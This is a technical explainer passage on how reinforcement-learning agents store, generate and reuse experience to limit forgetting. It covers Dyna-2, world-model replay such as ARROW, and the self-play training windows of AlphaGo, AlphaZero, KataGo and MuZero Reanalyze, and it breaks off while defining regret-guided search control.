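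The six-game result supports the objection, but it comes from a single run and has two possible explanations. Errors may have accumulated from one GAN to the next, or six games may have been too many for one GAN to learn. Training a GAN on real screens from all six games at once would distinguish between these explanations. A better generator should help in either case. *GRIm-RePR* (2019), a follow-up to RePR, tries to make the GAN prioritize the important features of the screen.

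### Dyna and simulated transitions

RePR generates isolated screens and gets their values from an old network. An agent can instead generate whole transitions, including the reward and next state. *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2008) describes the classic design, Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. A Dyna agent learns a model of its environment from real experience, then trains on both real transitions and ones it simulates with the model.

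Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of ten cells and finds a reward at the end for the first time. One-step Q-learning, updating after each move, raises only the value of the last move. Simulated moves from the other cells can then spread that value back to the start without another walk.

The simplest version, Dyna-Q, stores every transition and simulates experience by sampling from them, which is nearly the same as experience replay. A model offers more than replay only if it can predict the result of an action the agent never took in a given state, and those predictions may be wrong.

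### Permanent and temporary memories in Dyna-2

Dyna-2 is a version of Dyna for problems in which the agent can't represent the value of every state accurately. Silver and colleagues gave it two sets of weights and added their contributions:

value = (permanent weights · features) + (temporary weights · features)

The agent trains its permanent memory on real experience over many games. Before each move, it simulates games from the current position and trains its temporary memory on them. It clears the temporary memory at the start of the next real game.

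They tested this in Go on a 9×9 board. The features were nearly a million small patterns of stones, none bigger than 3×3. One pattern, the empty triangle, is usually bad but occasionally right. Suppose the permanent memory gives it a weight of −0.3, but simulated games from the current position show that it works well there. The temporary memory can then add 0.5, for a total of 0.2, without changing the permanent weight.

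The permanent memory trained on 100,000 games of self-play, but with that memory alone the program won only 5% of games against GnuGo, a standard opponent. With only the temporary memory, it slightly outperformed UCT, a leading form of Monte Carlo tree search that learns a separate value for each position. With both memories, it beat UCT by a significant margin.

Silver and colleagues wanted stronger play and didn't measure forgetting. But their design keeps simulated experience from overwriting what the agent learned from real games, because the two train separate weights. If both trained a single set of weights, the agent could damage its general knowledge each time it specialized in one position.

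### World models

When states are images, a neural network called a world model can take the place of Dyna's model. Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used one called DreamerV2. Its training repeats three steps:

1. **Train the model on real experience.** Draw recorded sequences from the replay buffer. The model learns to compress each image into a small internal state, predict the next internal state from the action taken, and reconstruct the image and reward.
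2. **Train the policy on imagined experience.** Start from a recorded observation and run the model forward, with the current policy choosing the actions. Update the policy and value estimates using the predicted rewards.
3. **Collect more.** Run the policy in the real environment and add the results to the buffer.

A world model lets an agent try new actions in a task it has left behind, which replaying old data directly does not, though the results are only as accurate as the model's predictions. The model also trains on real data every time, so its errors don't pass from one generator to the next as they do in RePR. However, the agent still needs a buffer, and a model trained from a FIFO buffer can forget old tasks as the buffer discards their data.

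Kessler and colleagues therefore kept one buffer across all tasks and compared ways of filling and sampling it, including reservoir sampling. The best combination, Continual-Dreamer, outperformed earlier methods that also work without a signal that the task has changed. The tests used Minigrid and MiniHack, two sets of small grid-based games.

Continual-Dreamer also needs no separate exploration schedule for each task. It trains several networks to predict the next internal state and gives the policy an extra reward where their predictions disagree, so the agent explores new tasks that the model can't yet predict. The method assumes that different tasks have different states. If the same room held a reward in one task and none in another, a model without task labels couldn't predict the reward correctly in both.

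### ARROW's two-part buffer

ARROW (Alyahya and colleagues, March 2026) applies the same idea to DreamerV3 with limited storage. It draws each batch at random from either the FIFO half or the reservoir half of its buffer. The two halves together hold 524,288 observations, half of DreamerV3's usual number. At 64×64 pixels in color, that would be about 6.4 GB uncompressed, so a world model does not replace storage to the extent that RePR's GAN does.

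The agents learned either six unrelated Atari games or six versions of the platform game CoinRun, which had changes such as plainer graphics or a different camera. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the level ARROW reached when it trained on that task alone. Forgetting is again the average drop by the end of the sequence. The table gives medians from five runs, and both agents had equal storage.

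| Tasks | Forgetting, ARROW | Forgetting, DreamerV3 | Final score, ARROW | Final score, DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.115 | 2.263 | 0.553 | −0.029 |
| Atari, reversed order | 0.264 | 0.893 | 0.811 | 0.012 |
| CoinRun | 0.154 | 0.416 | 0.672 | 0.847 |
| CoinRun, reversed order | −0.062 | 0.340 | 1.121 | 0.888 |

A drop of 2.263 is possible because DreamerV3 did unusually well at Frostbite while training on it, then lost that skill. The comparison is less extreme when the task order is reversed, but ARROW still has a large advantage. On CoinRun, DreamerV3 forgot more than ARROW but finished ahead in one of the two orders. Replaying old data matters less when the tasks have a lot in common, because practicing one also maintains skill at the others.

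Alyahya and colleagues also varied how they divided the buffer. In the first order of Atari games, forgetting fell from 0.341 when the reservoir had a quarter of the space to 0.115 with half and 0.019 with three quarters. But the agent learned new games more slowly as the reservoir grew. The results varied a lot between runs, and no division was best in every setting.

### A policy can forget what its world model remembers

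ARROW is based on the idea that an accurate world model will preserve the agent's skills. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested this by checking the parts of a DreamerV3 agent separately. The agent learned four MiniGrid tasks in turn and never discarded any experience, but in each of three runs it failed to retain the same task, a maze-like crossing on which its average return fell to between 0.25 and 0.51.

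The world model still distinguished successful steps in that task from unrewarded ones about as well as when the agent first learned the task. Its value estimates remained high, and it still predicted correctly when an episode would end. The policy had lost the skill even though the information needed to train it was intact.

Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. Training the policy to copy the best 25% of its own attempts in the model restored the skill in all three. Nijjer suggests that reinforcement learning failed because overoptimistic value estimates skewed its updates, but has not tested this.

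The next experiment used copying throughout training, with 50 updates for each earlier task after every 2,000 real steps. The agent retained all four tasks in all three runs, and all eight tasks in a longer sequence. With four tasks, copying increased computation by about 15%, and this increase grows with the number of tasks.

Much of the improvement came from copying good behavior, whether real or imagined. On the crossing task, plain replay averaged 0.37, and copying successful real episodes averaged 0.68. Copying imagined episodes raised the average to 0.82, perhaps because they show the current policy in a wider range of situations.

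Choosing which attempts to copy was harder than it sounds. In a short task with deadly lava, nearly all the imagined episodes ended within the 15 simulated steps, but the first scoring rule went on counting predicted value after the end. Between 10% and 38% of the attempts it selected had walked into the lava. The corrected rule first computes

Σ γᵗ · pₜ · rₜ

where rₜ is the predicted reward at step t and pₜ is the probability that the episode has lasted that long. Any attempt that scores above 0.3 ranks ahead of all those that merely promise a reward later. With this rule, the agent's performance on the lava task became much more stable.

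These experiments used small grid worlds with three runs per method, so it isn't clear that policies are the weak point in larger problems such as Atari. The method also sorts old experience by task, which requires some sign that a task has ended. Nijjer still starts every imagined episode from a stored real state and leaves generated starting points to future work.

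## How did AlphaGo and AlphaZero make and reuse their training games?

A learned world model can mispredict the result of an action, but a board game program can use the rules to determine which position follows each move. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, used this advantage in three programs. AlphaGo (2016) learned Go from both human games and self-play. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used self-play alone, and AlphaZero (2017) applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. AlphaGo's training had separate stages, while its successors continually generated new games and trained on recent ones.

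### Human games and a pool of old opponents

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A position typically allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every line of play. AlphaGo narrowed its search with a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe three stages of training in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. In the first stage, the policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs in 160,000 games from an online server. The dataset was complete before training began, so the program could shuffle its 28.4 million training positions. The network predicted 57% of the moves in a test set, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

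In the second stage, a copy of this network improved by playing. Its opponent was a version of itself chosen at random from a pool. The pool started with the imitation network, and the program added the current network after every 500 rounds of training. Each round consisted of 128 games, followed by one update. For every move a that the network had made in a position s, the update changed the weights ρ in proportion to

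z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game became more probable, and every move in a lost game became less so. This is an on-policy method, so the program played new games for each update instead of returning to old ones.

AlphaGo's opponent pool stores old policies, and the program generates new games against them. Silver and colleagues used the pool to keep the network from overfitting to its current opponent, since a network that plays only against its latest version can learn tactics that fail against any other opponent.

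Training lasted 10,000 rounds and no version was removed from the pool, which grew to about 20 versions. If every version was equally likely to be chosen, the imitation network was the opponent in about 1,800 rounds, and the last version added before training ended was the opponent in about 25. The oldest versions therefore got the most use.

After a day of this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Yet AlphaGo's search worked better when the imitation network suggested moves. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had trained the network to find the single best one.

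### One position from each game

The third stage trained the value network to predict the result of a game, z, from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on all the positions in the human games, but the network memorized the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on the test data.

The problem was that successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share a target, the game's result. The dataset held about 29 million positions but only 160,000 results, so each result was the target for about 180 positions on average.

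They replaced the human games with 30 million games of self-play and kept a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on the test data, which reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.008. The program generated each sample as follows:

1. Pick a random number U between 1 and 450.
2. Play the first U − 1 moves with the imitation network.
3. Play one legal move at random.
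4. Finish the game with the stronger policy network playing both sides.
5. Store the position after the random move, together with the final result.

The imitation network and the random move make the positions more varied. The stronger network plays every move after the stored position, so the game's result is an unbiased sample of how well that network does from that position. With this method, a game of 150 moves yields only one training sample.

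The new dataset also had nearly 190 times as many separate games as the old one, and a computer played them instead of people. The experiment shows that a value network needs many independent game results, but it doesn't show that the network must train on only one position from each game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later avoided most of the overfitting without this restriction in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper. They trained a single network on the human games to predict both moves and results, and gave errors in predicting results a hundredth of the weight of errors in predicting moves. The network's error in predicting results was 0.177 on the training data and 0.185 on the test data.

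The version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 was a step toward a continuous loop of play and training. The whole program, including its search, played fast games, and its value network learned from them. The team repeated this process several times.

### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

All three programs look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006. *Learning to Play* contrasts MCTS with the approach that had dominated game programs since the 1950s, which tried every move to avoid missing a hidden threat. MCTS is designed to focus on the most promising moves and leave many others unexplored.

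AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a position s and outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1, its prediction of the result. The search builds a tree of positions. For each move a from a position s, it stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits so far N(s, a), and the average value found after the move, Q(s, a). A single simulation has three steps:

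1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, repeatedly take the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until the search reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. **Evaluate.** Run the network once on that position and add it to the tree.
3. **Back up.** For every move on the path, add one to the visit count and include the new value in the average.

The term U is a bonus for exploration:

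U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all moves b from the position, and c controls how much the search explores. The bonus is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them more often.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its bonus is 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.06, for a total of 0.16. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 9 visits and an average value of 0.15. Its bonus is 0.1 × 10/10 = 0.10, for a total of 0.25, so the search tries B next. If B continues to do well, most later visits will go to it.

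The original AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging its value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses only its network's estimate.

After 1,600 simulations, the visit counts become search probabilities:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ determines how heavily the program weights its choice toward the most visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. If B receives 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, its search probability is 0.75, although the network gave it only 0.1.

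AlphaGo Zero learns from this difference by training its network to produce the search's answer directly, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Dyna-2, by contrast, discarded what it learned from simulated games before the next real game.

Silver and colleagues used Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, to measure how much the search adds. After 40 days of training, the network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The search therefore gives the network a much stronger player to imitate.

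### What AlphaGo Zero stores

For each position in a game of self-play, AlphaGo Zero stores three things:

(s, π, z)

These are the position, the search probabilities, and the result from the point of view of the player to move. The network then trains on the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match the search probabilities. The third penalizes large weights, θ, to limit overfitting. Its c is a small constant unrelated to the c in the search formula.

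Suppose the player to move went on to win, so z = 1, and the network's value was 0.2. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and the network gave them 0.5 each, the second term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly.

Unlike DQN's targets, AlphaGo Zero's do not change after the game is played. An old sample therefore trains the network to imitate the search of an earlier, usually weaker player, and to predict the result of a game between two such players. Limiting the age of stored games limits how outdated these targets can become.

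Fixed targets also have an advantage. Using the actual result of a game as the value target, rather than the network's own estimate of a later position, removes bootstrapping, one ingredient of the "deadly triad".

### The training loop in numbers

Three processes run at the same time:

- **Self-play.** The best player so far plays itself. It produces 25,000 games in each round, with 1,600 simulations per move, which take about 0.4 seconds.
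- **Training.** The network trains on batches of 2,048 positions, drawn uniformly at random from all positions in the latest 500,000 games. It saves a checkpoint, a copy of its weights, every 1,000 steps.
- **Testing.** Each new checkpoint plays 400 games against the best player. If it wins more than 55% of them, it becomes the best player and generates the next games.

The game window is a FIFO replay buffer that holds the latest 500,000 whole games. Each round adds 25,000 games, so the window spans 20 rounds and each new round replaces 5% of it. These rounds can come from fewer than 20 different players, because the same player continues whenever no checkpoint passes the test.

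Silver and colleagues report a three-day run and a longer one with a larger network. The table shows estimates of how much each run reused its games, assuming both had a steady pace and a window of 500,000 games.

| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Batches | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Positions drawn | 1.43 billion | 6.35 billion |
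| Average draws per game | about 290 | about 220 |
| Window as a share of all games | 10% | 1.7% |
| Time covered by the window | about 7 hours | about 17 hours |

The three-day run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.43 billion draws from 4.9 million games, which is about 290 draws per game. If a game lasts about 150 moves, the program draws each position about twice, compared with eight times for each transition in DQN. A repeated position usually appears in a different orientation, because the training data includes all eight rotations and reflections of the board.

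Training reuses each game's result much more than its positions. All 290 draws from a game share one result, apart from a change of sign depending on whose turn it is. AlphaGo's value network trained on 50 million batches of 32, so it used each of its 30 million results about 53 times. AlphaGo Zero thus returned to training on many samples with the same result, which had caused AlphaGo to overfit, but it had a steady supply of new games. Its network also had to predict moves, which Silver and colleagues believe encouraged it to learn features useful for both tasks.

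The test makes it unlikely that a checkpoint will be promoted by luck. A checkpoint exactly as strong as the best player would win 200 of the 400 games on average and have about a 2% chance of winning more than 220. A checkpoint that wins 55% of games in the long run passes only about half the time, while one that wins 60% almost always passes. Testing all 700 checkpoints from the three-day run at 400 games each takes 280,000 games, about 6% as many as the program played for training.

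### Noise and temperature

AlphaGo Zero varies its games in two ways. A player that always chose its most visited move would repeat the same few openings, so even a window of 500,000 games could cover few distinct positions.

For the first 30 moves of each game, the program sets the temperature to 1 and chooses moves in proportion to their visits. If three moves have 800, 600 and 200 visits, it plays them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. After that, it sets the temperature close to zero and always plays the most visited move. Checkpoint tests use the near-zero temperature from the first move because they are meant to measure strength.

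The program also adds noise at the start of each search. It replaces the network's probabilities for the moves in the current position with

P(s, a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

Here η is a random set of probabilities that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.03, which gives most of the total to a few moves. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise gives it 0.4, the search starts with a probability of about 0.10 for that move and will probably try it. If the move turns out badly, its average value is low and the search soon turns to other moves.

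To save computation, the program resigns games it judges clearly lost, so the positions that would have followed never enter the window. It plays 10% of games to the end regardless, to check that fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a game it could have won. These games also keep some positions from one-sided endings in the training data.

### AlphaZero drops the test

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the checkpoint test in the first account of AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero trains a single network continuously and always uses its latest weights for self-play.

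The team also published pseudocode, which erenon (2018) reposted online as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*. It shows that "latest" means the most recent checkpoint, which the trainer saves every 1,000 steps. Each self-play process loads that checkpoint at the start of a game and uses it until the game ends. The chess run took nine hours for 700,000 steps, so a new checkpoint appeared about every 46 seconds.

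AlphaZero can also learn from draws, which count as z = 0. It uses 800 simulations per move instead of 1,600. It doesn't add rotated and reflected positions, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry of Go. The Dirichlet parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, because the noise should be less concentrated in games with fewer legal moves.

AlphaZero also reused its games less than AlphaGo Zero did. Each 2017 run sampled 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.87 billion positions in all. The program played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, so it sampled about 65 positions per chess game, 119 per shogi game and 137 per Go game. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run sampled about 290 per game. Generating AlphaZero's games took far more hardware than learning from them, with 5,000 specialized chips used for self-play and 64 newer ones for training.

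In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It performed similarly in all the independent training runs. A program can therefore reach this level without testing its checkpoints. The match result isn't enough to tell whether dropping the test helped, because AlphaZero also trained with larger batches and many more games.

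### How large was AlphaZero's window?

The published accounts of AlphaZero differ on how much old experience it kept. The 2017 paper doesn't give a window size, but it says that settings are the same as AlphaGo Zero's unless otherwise specified, which implies 500,000 games. The main text of the 2018 paper also gives no size and refers readers to the pseudocode.

The pseudocode sets the window size to 1 million and stores whole games in a FIFO buffer. To draw a sample, the program picks a game with probability proportional to its length, then picks a random position within it, so every position in the window is equally likely to be chosen.

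DeepMind researchers later trained AlphaZero again to study what it learns about chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a buffer of the previous 1 million positions, not games. The researchers sampled at most 30 positions per game on average, because successive positions are closely related and using all of them may increase overfitting. AlphaGo's training data included only one position per game for the same reason.

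A million chess games contain about 80 million positions, based on a typical game of 80 moves, counting both sides. The table converts each size using that game length and the 63 games that AlphaZero produced per training step in its 2017 chess run.

| Source | Stated or implied window | Positions | Training steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero paper of 2017 | 500,000 games | 40 million | about 8,000 |
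| Pseudocode | 1 million games | 80 million | about 16,000 |
| McGrath and colleagues | 1 million positions | 1 million | about 200 |

A window of 1 million games would contain play from about 16 successive checkpoints, while a window of 1 million positions would usually contain play from only one or two, which is close to on-policy training. Even if the smaller window held only 30 positions from each game, it would cover about 530 training steps, less than the gap between checkpoints.

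McGrath and colleagues may have used a much smaller buffer than the original AlphaZero, or they may have written "positions" where they meant games. They don't compare their figure with the earlier ones. The pseudocode is the most direct evidence for the original program because it gives both the buffer's size and what it holds, but it is a simplified description, not the code DeepMind ran.

### What each part could do about forgetting

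These programs combine stored and generated experience, and each part protects against a different kind of loss.

| Part | Stores or generates | Possible protection against forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's opponent pool | Stores old policies and generates new games against them | Gives practice against old strategies |
| Game window | Stores recent games | Repeats recent lines of play after the player abandons them |
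| Self-play with search | Generates new games and better move choices | Corrects the network in positions it still reaches |
| Noise and temperature | Vary the new games | Bring back some abandoned moves |
| AlphaGo Zero's checkpoint test | Neither | Keeps a weaker checkpoint from generating games |

The window's protection is temporary. If AlphaGo Zero plays an opening for the last time in round 50, the window will contain no games with that opening by around round 70.

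Random move choice makes a complete disappearance less likely, at least early in the game. If an opening move gets one of the search's 1,600 visits, then at a temperature of 1 the program plays it in about 16 of the 25,000 games in a round, which leaves about 310 examples in a full window. A move that gets no visits cannot be played, but the noise occasionally gives such moves a visit. After move 30, the program no longer samples rare moves, so it reaches unusual late positions mainly through unusual openings or when the noise changes the search's first choice.

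Search can restore a skill that the network has partly lost. Suppose the network's probability for the correct reply to an attack has dropped to 1%. If a game reaches that attack, the search can still find that the reply works and store a high probability for it. But if the network's value estimates for the resulting positions have also become too low, the search may reject the correct reply, and the stored probabilities will reinforce the mistake. The game's result can still correct the value estimates, but only for positions that the program plays.

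AlphaGo's pool of earlier versions could reveal weaknesses that ordinary self-play misses, because an old opponent may still use a strategy that the current player has abandoned. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero generate their training games without these older opponents. AlphaGo Zero tests each new checkpoint, but only against the current best player. A checkpoint could therefore pass even if it can no longer counter an older strategy, as long as the best player no longer uses that strategy.

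## What happens when the mix of new and old games is changed?

AlphaZero trained on positions from recent games, kept their original search results, and started every new game from the opening position. Later programs changed all three. Some of these changes were tested in controlled comparisons, where the runs differed only in the setting under test. Others were design choices in programs that played well, which is little evidence of whether a different setting would have done better.

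### How many old games to keep

KataGo is an open-source Go program that follows AlphaZero's method but learns from far fewer games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced it, describes drawing training samples uniformly from a moving window of the most recent data. The window grows during training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a study of KataGo's weakness against opponents built to exploit it, gives the rule:

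m = (0.4 · m₀^0.35 / 0.65) · (N^0.65 − m₀^0.65) + m₀

Here N is the number of samples produced so far, m is the number in the window, and m₀ is the starting size of 250,000. The formula gives these sizes:

| Samples produced | Window | Share of all samples |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 1 million | 475,000 | 47% |
| 10 million | 1.8 million | 18% |
| 100 million | 7.7 million | 8% |
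| 1 billion | 34 million | 3% |

At first the window grows by 0.4 samples for each new sample. By 100 million samples it grows by about 0.05, so nearly every new sample replaces an old one. The earliest games, which a nearly random player produced, stay in the window for less time than later, better games.

Most runs in the 2024 study started from existing KataGo networks, with those networks' past training data loaded into the window. Otherwise the window would have shrunk back to about 250,000 samples, which was expected to cause overfitting. That is a sensible reason to keep more data, but KataGo's rule is still a design choice that was not selected by comparing window sizes.

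*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program trained from scratch in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43. The buffer's capacity grows in steps from 600,000 towards 20 million positions. It starts small so that new games soon replace the weakest early play, and grows so that a wider variety of positions survives later. When Braun took the final network, the buffer held 16 million of the 209 million positions produced, or about 8%. KataGo's formula would have kept 12 million.

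Each new position allows four training samples. A block of 500 updates with batches of 2,048 uses 1,024,000 samples, so it needs 256,000 new positions, and training waits if self-play hasn't produced them yet. Braun tested this ratio by comparing 4, 6.25 and 8 samples per position in runs of about 90 minutes. Strength was similar, and Braun chose 4 to keep the data fresher. These runs were short compared with a 60-hour run, however, and heavy reuse may do damage later in training. Braun reports no comparison of buffer sizes and lists a larger buffer among the next things to try.

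Leaving positions out of the buffer caused problems in an earlier version of the program. To stop very long games from dominating training, Braun excluded their final moves and gave those moves less search. The program then had little practice at finishing games it was winning. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the move limit, and 36–38% of new samples took their result from a rough estimate at the cutoff. Training on these unreliable results made the program even worse at finishing. Their influence could persist even as the bad samples left the buffer, because the network trained on them was still producing the new games. The program recovered after Braun restored the endgame positions and changed several other settings, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

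The best controlled comparison of window sizes uses Connect Four, a game that computers have solved completely. In *Expediting Self-Play Learning in AlphaZero-Style Game-Playing Agents*, Björnsson, Jónsson and Jónsson (2023) could therefore check each network's value estimates against the true result of every position. They trained networks on games from the agent's last 20 or last 40 generations, with 5,000 games per generation. They tested both window sizes with ordinary AlphaZero training and with their own method, which at first concentrates search and training on the last part of each game.

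With Björnsson and colleagues' method, the agent with the smaller window eventually started to judge positions less accurately, while the one with the larger window kept improving. They see the decline as a sign of overfitting to recent self-play games, which older data can correct. The ordinary agent did not benefit from the extra data in the same way. They attribute this to the labels in games from early in training, which are poor for opening positions, because both sides go on to make many mistakes, but fairly accurate for endgames. An agent that gives the poor labels little weight can keep old games more safely. Against a perfect opponent, however, the larger window gave only a slight edge.

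AlphaGateau, a chess program, shows the trade-off between keeping old games and playing new ones. Its network treats the board as a graph, with squares joined by possible moves. Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, compared three setups:

| Setup | Training time | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 256 new games per round, no older data | 39 hours | Lowest |
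| 256 new games per round, window of 1 million positions | 60 hours | A little higher |
| 1,024 new games per round | 198 hours | Highest |

Rigaux and Kashima found that the agent that relied more on new games improved faster per round of training but more slowly per hour of running time. They conclude that keeping some old data is a good compromise.

The first two rows are close to a controlled comparison, but the window changed the amount of training as well as the data. The agent made one pass over its data per round, so a full window of a million positions meant about 7.6 times as many updates. Extra passes alone brought only marginal gains, which suggests that the older positions helped. Rigaux and Kashima trained each network only once, so a small difference could be due to chance.

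AlphaGateau's window is also unusual in that it discards positions at random. Each round adds about 131,000 new positions and fills the rest of the window with a random selection from the previous one. A stored position therefore has about an 87% chance of surviving each round. About half remain after five rounds and a quarter after ten, whereas a FIFO window of the same size would have dropped them all by the eighth. Rigaux and Kashima briefly tried keeping the newest million positions instead and had little success, but they don't give figures.

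### Refreshing old samples with a new search

An old position may still be useful when its stored search result is out of date. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of the game instead of relying on the rules, and searches with that model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced it together with a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which updates stored samples in three steps:

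1. Take a position from an earlier game.
2. Search it again with the latest network.
3. Train the network on the new search probabilities instead of the stored ones.

The observations, actions and rewards stay the same. If the original search gave the best move a probability of 0.2 and a search with the current network gives it 0.7, the program can learn the higher probability without playing another game.

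MuZero Reanalyze uses fresh search probabilities in 80% of its updates. It also refreshes the value target, which is

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γ · uₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ · v⁻ₜ₊ₙ

where each u is a recorded reward and v⁻ is the estimate of a recent copy of the network, which works like DQN's target network. The variant uses n = 5 instead of 10, so fewer of the rewards in the target depend on what the older player did.

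MuZero Reanalyze draws 2.0 samples per stored state, compared with 0.1 for ordinary MuZero. If the draws are random, ordinary MuZero never trains on about 90% of its states, while Reanalyze misses about 14%. Reanalyze also cuts the weight of the value loss from 1 to 0.25 to keep the extra reuse from overfitting the value estimates.

MuZero Reanalyze reached a median score of 731% of human performance across 57 Atari games, using 200 million frames per game. Ordinary MuZero reached 2,041% using 20 billion frames per game, a hundred times as many. The two runs differ in too many settings to show how much the refreshed targets contributed.

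*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) is a cleaner test because it varied only the fraction of training that used reanalysed data, in the game Ms. Pac-Man. Adjusting this fraction let MuZero train with very different amounts of new experience. At the extreme, the agent can learn from a fixed set of recorded games without playing any itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this makes the method attractive when new experience is hard to obtain.

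In board games, generating new experience takes little computing beyond the search itself. Searching an old position again takes about as much computing as searching a new one, but searching a new one also helps produce a new game result. Braun tried reanalysis in an earlier version of the chess program but dropped it when redesigning the buffer, and never measured whether it improved the network more than the same amount of fresh self-play. The case for reanalysis is therefore much stronger for Atari games or robots than for chess.

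Reanalysis could protect an old skill by training the program on updated answers for positions it no longer reaches, as long as those positions are still in the buffer. But badly wrong value estimates can mislead the search, as they can in self-play, and in reanalysis the mistake would replace a correct stored answer.

### Starting new games from old positions

A program can also go back to an old position and play on from there. Because AlphaZero always starts from the opening position, it sees relatively few unusual late positions. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, changed this with a method called Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of positions:

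1. **Choose a start.** With a fixed probability, begin from the opening position. Otherwise, draw a position from the archive, with each entry equally likely.
2. **Play.** Continue as AlphaZero would, with some random choice in the first few moves after the starting point.
3. **Store.** Put the game's samples in the replay buffer for training and add its positions to the archive.

In another version, separate processes play full games and save the positions reached during search, including ones that never appeared on the board.

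The archive stores positions without their old targets, so a position from an early game gets a new search and a new game result each time the program starts from it. MuZero Reanalyze runs a new search but doesn't play a new game from the position, and Trudeau and Bowling point out that it therefore explores less.

They trained each method 30 times on Connect Four and on Go with a 9×9 board, then had the resulting networks play each other. The table gives Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero at two points in training:

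| Archive | Connect Four, halfway | Connect Four, end | 9×9 Go, one third | 9×9 Go, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All played positions | 54% | 64% | 79% | 64% |
| Recent played positions | 48% | 59% | 80% | 66% |
| Recent searched positions | 58% | 63% | 75% | 65% |
| Reservoir of searched positions | 51% | 60% | 79% | 67% |

In Go, Go-Exploit's advantage over AlphaZero was largest early on. The two ended up with similar win rates against a fixed outside opponent, so the main benefit was faster learning. The choice of archive made little difference by the end. These short runs measured playing strength but not whether the program had kept its older skills, and a reservoir might help more with keeping them.

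One likely reason for the gain is that fewer positions share each game's result, which reduces a problem that AlphaGo's value network also had. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so the same number of positions comes from more games. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit finished more than 147 games per round of training, while AlphaZero finished about 75. Go-Exploit also predicted results more accurately, with a squared error of 0.21 to 0.24 compared with AlphaZero's 0.29. It was more accurate even in games that began from the opening position, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on.

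KataGo uses a milder version of this idea, sometimes returning to an earlier position and playing a different move. When Trudeau and Bowling added KataGo's starting rules to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it learned slightly faster than before but not nearly as fast as Go-Exploit.

### Starting from the agent's own mistakes

Go-Exploit draws its starting positions uniformly, so as the agent improves, more and more of its games begin from positions it already handles well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead favor positions that the agent misjudged. They call the size of the misjudgment regret:

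R(s) = average of (V(sᵢ) − z)² from position s to the end of the game

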